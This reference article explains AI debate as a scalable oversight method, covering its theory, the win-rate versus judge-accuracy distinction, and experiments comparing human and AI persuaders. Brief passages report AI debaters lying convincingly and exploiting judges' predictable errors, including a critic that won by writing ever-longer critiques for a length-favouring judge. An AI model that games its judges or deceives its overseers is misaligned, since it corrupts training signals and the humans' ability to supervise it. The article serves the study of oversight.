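# Human debaters and human judges in AI debate as a method of oversight

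## Two human roles in an AI debate

AI debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor can't reliably check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who is either a human or a model standing in for one, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*.

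Researchers define scalable oversight differently. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) focused on protocols that let humans give accurate training signals to superhuman AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) described weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Under that last definition, an experiment can count as scalable oversight without any human in it, so a debate result is not necessarily evidence about people.

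### The basic game

Two AIs receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner by deciding which answer is correct. Whatever reward one side gains, the other loses. A debater is any AI or human who argues for an answer.

Suppose the question is whether a 10,000-line software update is safe to install. Alice (an AI) answers yes. Bob (another AI or a second copy of Alice) answers no, because line 4,212 writes users' passwords to a public log. Alice replies that a later line deletes the log. Bob replies that the deletion runs only once a day. A judge who could not have audited the whole update can still read the two disputed lines and see who is right about them.

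The opposed rewards give Bob a reason to look for line 4,212. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a version of this scheme at Google DeepMind. One side wrote a solution to a mathematics problem and the other criticised it. They sampled a weaker model's verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

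The verdict in that experiment was a training signal. Over many debates the AIs shift towards whatever wins, and the hope is that honest answers win. Irving and colleagues pointed out that after training, the system can simply give its answer without a debate. They also expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

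A verdict can also help a person with a single decision, such as whether to install this update today. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, distinguished oversight that produces training signals from a person at deployment deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The same error rate has different consequences in the two uses. Misjudging one answer leads to one bad decision, but a judge who predictably makes the same mistake thousands of times in training teaches the AI to aim for it. Winning by exploiting the judge's predictable errors instead of being right is usually called judge hacking.

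### Arguing against an AI and judging between two

People who ask whether humans can keep up with AI in a debate may have either of two questions in mind.

To test whether a human contestant can beat an AI, the human argues for one answer, the AI argues for the opposing answer, and a third party picks the winner. The human wins by getting the third party's vote, whether or not the human's answer is true.

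A human judge chooses between opposing answers defended by two AIs, without arguing for either. Exactly one answer is correct, and the judge succeeds by choosing it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific and technological developments, and non-experts decided which copy had the facts right.

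Human debaters can also face each other instead of an AI. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who argued as proxies for future AI systems. Such debates can show how skilled argument affects a judge, but not whether a human would beat an AI.

People who would lose a debate can often still judge it well. A bus driver called for jury service in a fraud trial would probably lose if she had to argue either side against a barrister (a specialist courtroom advocate), because she wouldn't know which records to request or which witness to press. As a juror, she doesn't need to know these things. If the prosecution says that the director signed a contract in London on 3 March, and the defence barrister produces border records showing that he was in Singapore all that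 week, she can easily see that the records undermine the prosecution's story, even though she could not have found them herself.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language announcement of the method, used a similar comparison, with expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The comparison doesn't prove much on its own, because jurors might be guessing if the trial depended on two accountants disagreeing about how to value derivatives. As Michael and colleagues noted, critics of adversarial trials also complain that verdicts follow differences in skill between the advocates. Their remedy for AI debate is to have the same model argue both sides, but using a human as one of the debaters would bring back the difference in skill.

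Conversely, a champion debater who beats an AI in front of an audience has shown they can persuade people, but might still be a poor judge of two AIs arguing about protein chemistry.

### Win rate and judge accuracy

Consultancy is the standard comparison for debate in these experiments. One AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent, and the judge can usually question it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback and assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. For that reason, Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that it was an easy baseline to beat.

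In a hidden-text design, the debaters can read a source, often a short story, while the judge sees only what they quote from it. The debaters' extra information stands in for greater ability. Kenton and colleagues see a drawback in this, because superhuman AI would probably also exceed its judges in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and withholding a text reproduces none of those gaps.

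Researchers report two measures in these designs. Win rate is the share of debates that one side wins, whether or not it argued for the truth. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, computed it by counting how often the judge picked a given debater's answer, which requires no answer key. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had the debaters swap sides and averaged the results. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, so measuring it requires an answer key. Khan and colleagues measured it in debates between two copies of the same model.

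A debater's win rate can differ widely from the judge's accuracy. If two identical debaters meet many times and each defends the correct answer in half of the debates, by symmetry each wins about 50%, whether the judge is always right or tosses a coin. The judge's accuracy is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second, so it can't be inferred from the win rate.

Suppose one debater wins 90% of its debates, again with the correct answer in exactly half. Even if it wins every debate in which it is right, it must also win 80% of those in which it is wrong. The judge is then correct in 100% of the first half and 20% of the second, for an accuracy of 60%, the highest possible at that win rate. For any win rate above one half, the maximum accuracy is 1.5 minus the win rate. If a human debater beat an AI 90% of the time under these rules, the result would show, among other things, that the judge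 was mostly following the better arguer.

Win rate and judge accuracy may still rise together across a range of debaters. Khan and colleagues found that debaters rated as more persuasive produced higher judge accuracy when they debated copies of themselves, while more persuasive consultants produced lower accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to win debates and saw judge accuracy rise by 4 percentage points; training consultants to persuade brought no such gain. Both results come from hidden-text experiments with language models as judges, so they may not fully carry over to human judges. But they do show that judge accuracy can't be inferred from a win rate without knowing the protocol.

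### A simple model of the verdict

The following model is this reference's own illustration. It comes from no published paper, and its inputs are invented. Assume that one answer is correct and that the case for the other contains a decisive flaw. Let *f* be the flaw-finding rate: how often the honest debater finds and states that flaw. Let *r* be the recognition rate: how often the judge rules correctly once the honest debater has stated it. Let *g* be the chance of a correct verdict when nobody states the flaw. Then

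P(correct verdict) = f × r + (1 − f) × g

With a capable AI as the honest debater and a reasonably good human judge, f might be 0.9, r 0.85 and g 0.4. Here g is below one half because a judge who hears a persuasive false case go unanswered should do worse than a coin toss. The chance of a correct verdict is then fr + (1 − f)g = 0.765 + 0.04 = 0.805.

If a weak human takes the honest debater's role and the judge stays the same, f falls to 0.2 and the result is 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.49. The judge is as perceptive as before, but the debater seldom gives the judge anything to notice. Even a perfect judge, with r = 1, would reach only 0.52.

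Finally, if f returns to 0.9 and the judge is weaker, with r = 0.55, the result is 0.495 + 0.04 = 0.535. A flawless debater (f = 1) would raise this only to 0.55.

So two different failures both bring accuracy close to chance, and telling them apart requires reading the transcripts. Michael and colleagues did this for the human debates that their judges got wrong, using tags that could overlap. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, which resembles a low f. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, which resembles a low r.

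The harm a weak debater does depends heavily on g. The nearest measurement is probably the consultancy condition in the same study, where a human consultant argued for the wrong answer with no opponent to expose it. Judges still chose correctly about 60% of the time. With g = 0.6, the weak human's figure rises from 0.49 to 0.65, and the gap between strong and weak debaters shrinks. Each extra point of f raises accuracy by r − g points, so finding flaws doesn't help if judges do no better after hearing the flaw than they would have done without it.

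Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a similar condition in experiments. They paired stronger debater models with weaker judge models on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings is a small sample.

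The formula leaves out a lot. An honest debater may find a real flaw but describe it so vaguely that the judge overlooks it. Then r depends on the debater as well as the judge, and the 0.49 for a weak human is too high unless she explains the flaws she finds as clearly as the AI would. An honest debater may also know that an argument is false but be unable to locate the error because the argument has so many steps. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it lowers f even when the debater is skilled.

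The formula also has no term for invented flaws. A dishonest debater can attack a true answer, and the attack may work. In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, early training runs had no word limit on critiques. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but sometimes left the critic no room to make its point.

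Real debates also run for several rounds, so small failures compound. Zhang and colleagues modelled a person questioning a single AI about a true claim. Each round has a probability that the AI responds adequately and a probability that the person checks the response correctly. Multiplying these probabilities across all rounds gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance that the person accepts the claim. If each probability is 0.95, this minimum falls to about 0.60 after five rounds.

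## The 2018 debate proposal and what it asks of the human

When Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018, language models could not yet converse well enough to test it. Their paper is mostly theory and thought experiments, with one small experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. In the method they proposed, the human's only job is to judge the debate.

### Tasks people can do, check, or check only with help

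The 2018 debate proposal begins by sorting tasks according to how a person can help train an AI to do them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph or using a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and the AI learns by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to do, but a person can still recognize success. Nobody can work out by hand how each joint of an oddly built robot should move to produce a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that he is bad at gymnastics but can tell when someone else does a flip gracefully.

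Some answers look right but are wrong. Suppose an AI prepares a company's accounts and counts the same £40,000 invoice twice, under two slightly different supplier names. The finance director might read the accounts for a week without noticing, but if a second AI puts the two invoices side by side, she will see the problem in seconds. The second AI could also be wrong, or lying. If the company really did buy two identical machines, she needs someone to show her the two delivery notes. Any objection can itself be flawed, as can the reply to it, so Irving and colleagues proposed letting two AIs answer each other until the judge has enough information to decide.

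Irving said in the interview that he had long thought it ridiculous to pile explanations on explanations. He changed his mind after the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. If each new explanation is used to point out a flaw in the one before it, the process becomes a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and AlphaGo had shown how well AI could learn such games.

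### Alaska, Bali and the game of Go

The first worked debate in the 2018 proposal is about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater gives up, believing that nothing further would change the judge's mind.

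The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when a debate should stop. After Bob's first statement, the judge may have felt sure of Bali because they had forgotten about passports. After Alice's objection, they may have felt sure of Alaska because they didn't know about the faster passport service. The debaters had to think of both points, while the judge only had to see that a late passport rules Bali out and a faster one makes it possible again.

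If Alice had replied to "Bali" with "Wait, Hawaii!", she should have lost, because by switching she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best answer. Each debate therefore follows a single line of argument, which keeps it short. Irving and colleagues compared it to one path through a huge tree of possible arguments and replies. But one path is good evidence about the whole tree only if strong debaters chose it. If Alice never thinks of the passport, the debate is still short and clear, but the judge picks Bali for its weather.

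Their other example was Go. Suppose AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, proposes the best move in some position. Only a player roughly as strong as AlphaZero could tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, the first copy can reply, and so on until the game ends. A novice can then count the score and name the winner. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) returns to this example and explains that no human could have told AlphaZero which moves to make, but training worked because it is easy to check who has won a finished game.

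Even so, a novice can usually say only who won a game, not which moves were mistakes. Irving and colleagues raised this as an objection to a variant of debate in which the judge scores each statement separately.

Go is also an unusually favourable case because the final score is indisputable. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, contrasted it with questions such as which restaurant to visit or which of two immigration policies is better for society. They warned that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer in debates about such questions. The holiday debate is closer to the restaurant question than to Go, because someone still has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough and whether Bali is worth the trouble.

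### Lying and refuting lies

Irving and colleagues rested the method on one central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Irving and colleagues wrote that debate assumes lying is harder than arguing against a lie, given a human judge. They were comparing debate with amplification, a related method in which a human must also think up the probing questions. The liar in a debate has to build a false case that survives every attack, while the honest debater needs to find only one flaw in it. If the judge tosses a coin, refuting a lie doesn't help the honest debater win, and the assumption is false. It may still be true if a human loses an argument to a much stronger AI, because it concerns debaters of similar strength.

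They presented the claim as something to test in each setting. They also hoped that at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, and that training two copies of an AI against each other would get close to such an equilibrium. Nobody assigns either AI a false answer in this scheme, and both may give the same answer if they think it will win.

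Kovařík and Carey examined the claim in a simple model in which the world is a list of features and the debaters take turns revealing them. Every revealed feature is true, and the judge draws perfect conclusions from what is revealed. If each debater has *N* turns and the answer depends on at most *N* features, the honest debater can reveal everything relevant and win.

With fewer turns, this guarantee disappears. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 100 switches are on. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the debaters have time to reveal only 90. The judge knows no more about the answer at the end than at the beginning. So even a faultless judge can fail when the question can't be reduced to a short dispute.

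### Counting primes with a judge who can't

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, *H*, to see how much a weak judge could achieve. *H* reads a question and some statements and returns true or false. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

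On its own, *H* can answer only the questions that fast programs can answer. If a single AI supplies a solution for *H* to check, *H* can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify, like a very large sudoku. With two opposed debaters, the answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = true

In words, Alice can make an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, so that *H* finally sides with her. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, these debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a Go game with a limit on turns.

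The proof takes only a few lines because a textbook theorem already puts every PSPACE problem into this alternating form. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful debaters convincing a fast judge back to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem by counting primes. Their procedure can be shown on the range from 1 to 16, which contains six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice falsely claims there are seven. She must split her total between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, Alice splits that count between the two halves of the smaller range, and they continue until one number is left.

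| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge never sees the column of true splits. The judge checks that each of Alice's splits adds up to her total, and then whether 15 is prime. It isn't (15 = 3 × 5), so Alice loses. If she had truthfully said six, every half Bob could have picked would have had a correct count, and he could not have won.

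Doubling the range adds one round. For a range up to about a billion, the judge checks 30 small sums and tests one number, which a schoolchild with a calculator could probably do.

Bob's job is much harder. In every round he has to know which half contains the lie, which means knowing how many primes are in it. Suppose he can't count primes and guesses instead, and Alice always puts her lie in just one half. In the small example he must guess right four times in a row, a chance of 1 in 16. If he ever picks a half with a true count, Alice can defend it honestly to the end, and the judge will accept her false total without making a mistake. In the previous section's model, the recognition rate *r* is 1, the flaw-finding rate *f* is 1/16, and the chance *g* of a correct verdict without the flaw is 0, so accuracy is 1/16, or about 6%. Over a range of a billion numbers, it would be about one in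 a billion.

Later theory further reduced the judge's part. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge has to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every intermediate value in a computation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For a computation with about a million elementary logic steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob disputes and three to check it. The protocol again assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

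These results don't show that people can judge well. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and acknowledged that its judges are limited but make no errors. The outcome of such a debate depends heavily on the final check, so if the judge believes that 15 is prime, Alice wins however well Bob has argued.

### What the debaters need

The debaters must be roughly equal in strength. Irving and colleagues warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he can't refute. Their solution was self-play, in which both sides share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

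Even with self-play, one debater speaks first. Irving et al. suggested that if the order turned out to matter, the debaters could speak simultaneously, or each debate could be run twice, with the order reversed the second time. They also considered a handicap like the 6.5 points that Go awards the second player, but weren't sure how to get such fine-grained scores from human judges.

Debate can fail even between equally strong debaters if both are too weak. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined a debater who claims that there are no black swans in the world when exactly one exists. The opponent can win by pointing to it, but has to find it first. Li and colleagues likewise noted that the original protocols can fail between equally matched debaters with finite computing power, because of obfuscated arguments.

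To make the honest debater's job more manageable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in 2023 in which that debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. The protocols require the AI to be able to write out its reasoning in a form that a human could verify, given enough time and care.

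Li and colleagues went further in 2026 by penalising fragile arguments. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of 99 published papers support it. If she claims exactly 50, one bad paper would overturn her case, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under their rules, he can object that the argument is too fragile, and she loses. If she claims 66 and the true number is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob can then pick one at random, without knowing where the lies are, and have about a one-in-four chance of exposing one. Repeated debates raise the odds. The honest debater therefore needs to know less, but the human still has to judge the last sub-claim correctly.

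### What the judge needs

Irving and colleagues argued that above some threshold of judge competence, the main limit on debate is what the AIs can do. They gave no figure for this threshold and said that humans might fall below it.

The main worry in the 2018 proposal was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both AIs know to be true but the judge rejects. Later experiments have measured several such biases. The suggested remedies included taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, and training people to judge. If all of these fell short, it might be enough to know which kinds of question people judge badly and not use debate for them.

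The judge also has to follow the dispute. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics unknown to the judge. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says that the lemma follows from earlier results. They narrow the disagreement to one inference:

1. The free functor is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
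3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor.

Both debaters accept the first three lines, but Alice denies the fourth. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that she is wrong, because the fourth line follows from the first three whatever the words mean. Alice can't switch to disputing another line, because she has already committed to the fourth as the first mistake.

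Irving and colleagues expected readers to be rightly uneasy about this example. They asked whether people are good at checking logic full of words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks valid. They also worried that a person might understand any three consecutive statements in a 100-statement debate and still lose track of the whole.

A judge can also misread the question. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described an informal debate about quantum computing in which he argued for the true answer. The judge misunderstood Irving's framing of the question early on and nobody noticed, which made the true answer harder to defend than it should have been.

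Some of the rules also conflict with how people usually judge arguments. Refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, even if the others go unrefuted. Suppose Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one. Alice should win, but a judge used to ordinary arguments may still side with Bob because the moving one was memorable. Judges should also reward a debater who says "I don't know", but only if the debater can show that the question is too hard. Otherwise both AIs could say "I don't know" every time.

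Irving and colleagues wrote that whether humans are good enough judges is an empirical question. They cared about how judging would fail as well as how often, because a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance does no harm, whereas successful lies "could be disastrous".

*AI Safety via Debate* assumes that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and it never requires a human to match a debater's ability. Its plan to train a model to predict human verdicts also relies on this assumption. That model can be less capable than the debaters, and so need less training data, only if judging is easier than debating.

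Irving was less sure of this a year later. He said in the interview that if a model has to reach human level before it can judge, developers must first find some other way to make that model trustworthy, which is the problem debate was meant to solve. He hoped that checking whether one statement follows from the previous one would be easier than producing a long chain of reasoning, but he considered the question unresolved.

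### The digit experiment

The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained to name a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time.

Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit, while the other chose a false digit at the start and had to stick to it. They took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Because one player always argued for the true digit, the honest player's win rate is also the judge's accuracy. With four pixels in total, the honest player won 85.2% of the debates, whereas the judge was 48.2% accurate when shown four random pixels.

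The change in rules probably accounts for some of the improvement. With random pixels, the judge had to choose among ten digits, but in the debate it chose between two. The debate rules also favored the liar in one respect, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. They also ran a version in which the judge still chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice was a win for the liar. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are more comparable to the random-pixel results of 59.4% and 48.2%, and they still show that debate helped.

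The players chose their moves by search rather than training. Before each move, the search simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge itself to evaluate how each would turn out. A human judge could not give 10,000 verdicts before every sentence of a debate. Both players had the same search power, so they were evenly matched, as debate requires. The experiment also removed most of what makes human judging uncertain. The players could not misrepresent a pixel, and the judge had no language to misread or long argument to follow. The experiment shows that opposed players can help a weak judge, but it leaves open whether a person is a good enough judge. It also doesn't test whether a person could beat an AI, because no people took part.

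Irving and colleagues tried a similar game with people in all three roles. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in ordinary language, and could each reveal one pixel to a judge who couldn't see the picture. The honest side tended to win, but the researchers kept no formal results. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask questions, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie on the spot. A capable AI might find this much easier, so the honest side may have won partly because human liars are limited in this way.

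## Expert humans arguing against AI

The 2018 debate proposal does not require people to out-argue an AI. Researchers have since tested whether people can, usually out of concern about political persuasion rather than to find a way to supervise AI. The tests differ in who argues, who decides the outcome and whether that person hears both sides. Most use questions with no agreed answer, such as whether the government should subsidise preschool.

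### One-to-one persuasion

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, participants first rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. One policy was to raise the UK state pension age, even if this meant people in demanding jobs had to work into their late 60s. Each participant then chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to raise this rating. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers measured a persuader's effect by how much higher the final ratings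 were than the control group's.

Each participant heard from only one persuader, so if the persuader quoted a misleading figure about life expectancy, only the participant could challenge it. The study measured the change in each participant's opinion. It could not mark that opinion right or wrong, because nobody can look up whether raising the pension age is the correct policy.

The human and AI persuaders didn't argue with each other in these conversations either. Hackenburg (2026) previewed experiments of this kind in a talk titled *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, but the champions and the AIs spoke to different participants, and the researchers compared how much those participants' views changed.

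Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of people to compete against AI at persuasion, three of them chosen for skill or experience. The first group was 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. For the second, they ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The third was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

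The debaters voted on which policies to argue for and had three weeks to prepare. In every group except the ordinary Prolific recruits, the four best persuaders won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. For each conversation, debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone who moved people half as far as the AI would earn £7.50.

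| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific recruits | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Policies 7 days in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 paid hours and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 |
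| AI | – | – | About 13 |

The AI beat the ordinary recruits by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the canvassers by 5.9 and the elite debaters by 4.6. If the control group ended at 50, people who had talked to an elite debater would end at about 58, and people who had talked to the AI at about 63.

The skilled human groups differed so little that their order is uncertain. Elite debaters did only about a point better than tournament winners, who had no professional training in persuasion. Selecting talented amateurs seems to have provided most of the benefit of years of competitive debating.

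Averages could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The best of the 318, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 fewer than the AI's average. The method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could hide someone exceptional. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly above the AI, but chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

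### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

After the first experiment, 43 of the elite debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own conversations to see how far each had shifted the listener's view and what the AI would have written at any point.

After the coaching, the experts' messages were about ten words longer, and they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, which includes zero, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

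The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. In the first experiment it had led the same group by 6.0 points. (The 4.6 points given above is lower because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

The researchers also limited the AI to roughly human speed and reply length. In the first experiment, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average. The constrained AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. It tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI did 4.2 points better than the constrained one.

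This suggests that the AI's lead came mainly from how much it could say in the time available. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unconstrained and about 12 when constrained. Slowing it down also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100 each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by roughly half as much.

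Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

The number of *accurate* claims was a weaker predictor, explaining 75% of the variation. The researchers concluded that claims probably persuade whether or not they are true, which would be a problem for any judge who has to pick the true side. However, this evidence is a correlation across 13 groups that also differed in other ways. The slowed-down AI is stronger evidence because the researchers changed its behaviour deliberately, but they changed its speed and message length together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

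The chat software also slowed the human debaters. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so debaters had to retype anything they had prepared. Debaters also couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. They took 95 seconds to type 54 words. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 in that time. The AI's lead might therefore be smaller in a spoken debate. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, and they pointed out that speech differs from text in many ways besides speed.

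### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for this charity between 2016 and 2023, and they earned £140 an hour for taking part. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve in practice.

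Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. As with the policies, participants heard only one side, with nobody arguing that they should keep the money or give it to another charity. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is also easier than setting up a monthly donation.

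A revised version of the paper added a September 2026 follow-up survey, which the researchers had not preregistered. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points but had lost most of its original lead. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants received another £1, and the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on their donations.

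### When the opponent is also the listener

Hackenburg and colleagues kept the persuader and the listener separate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had each participant both argue against an opponent and report whether the opponent had persuaded them.

Researchers recruited 900 people in the United States for short debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, on a randomly assigned side. Participants wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, with three or four minutes for each. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

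Suppose Dana has to argue for school uniforms. She rates the proposition 4 before the debate and 3 afterwards, so she has moved one point towards her opponent. To put everyone on the same scale, Salvi and colleagues converted each rating *A* into agreement with the opponent's side:

Agreement with opponent = 6 − *A* if the participant argued for the proposition, and *A* if the participant argued against it

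Dana's score rises from 2 to 3. If she had argued against uniforms and given the same two ratings, her score would have fallen from 4 to 3, because she would have moved away from an opponent who supported uniforms.

No third party judged who had argued better. Dana might have made the stronger case and still changed her mind, perhaps because her opponent mentioned something she hadn't thought of. She might also have argued badly and kept her original view. Her score is therefore a poor measure of her debating skill.

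In some debates, the opponent also knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two humans, which means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two kinds of opponent weren't equally persuasive. Without the information, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human opponent, but the confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so GPT-4 may have been no better. The same information did not measurably help human opponents.

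GPT-4 may not have won by tailoring its arguments to each person. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information, but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They now say that this comparison can't establish whether personal information helped.

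Arguing for a side may also have affected what participants believed. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. An opponent may therefore have had to overcome the effect of arguing on the participant's beliefs, which would not apply to someone who only read the debate.

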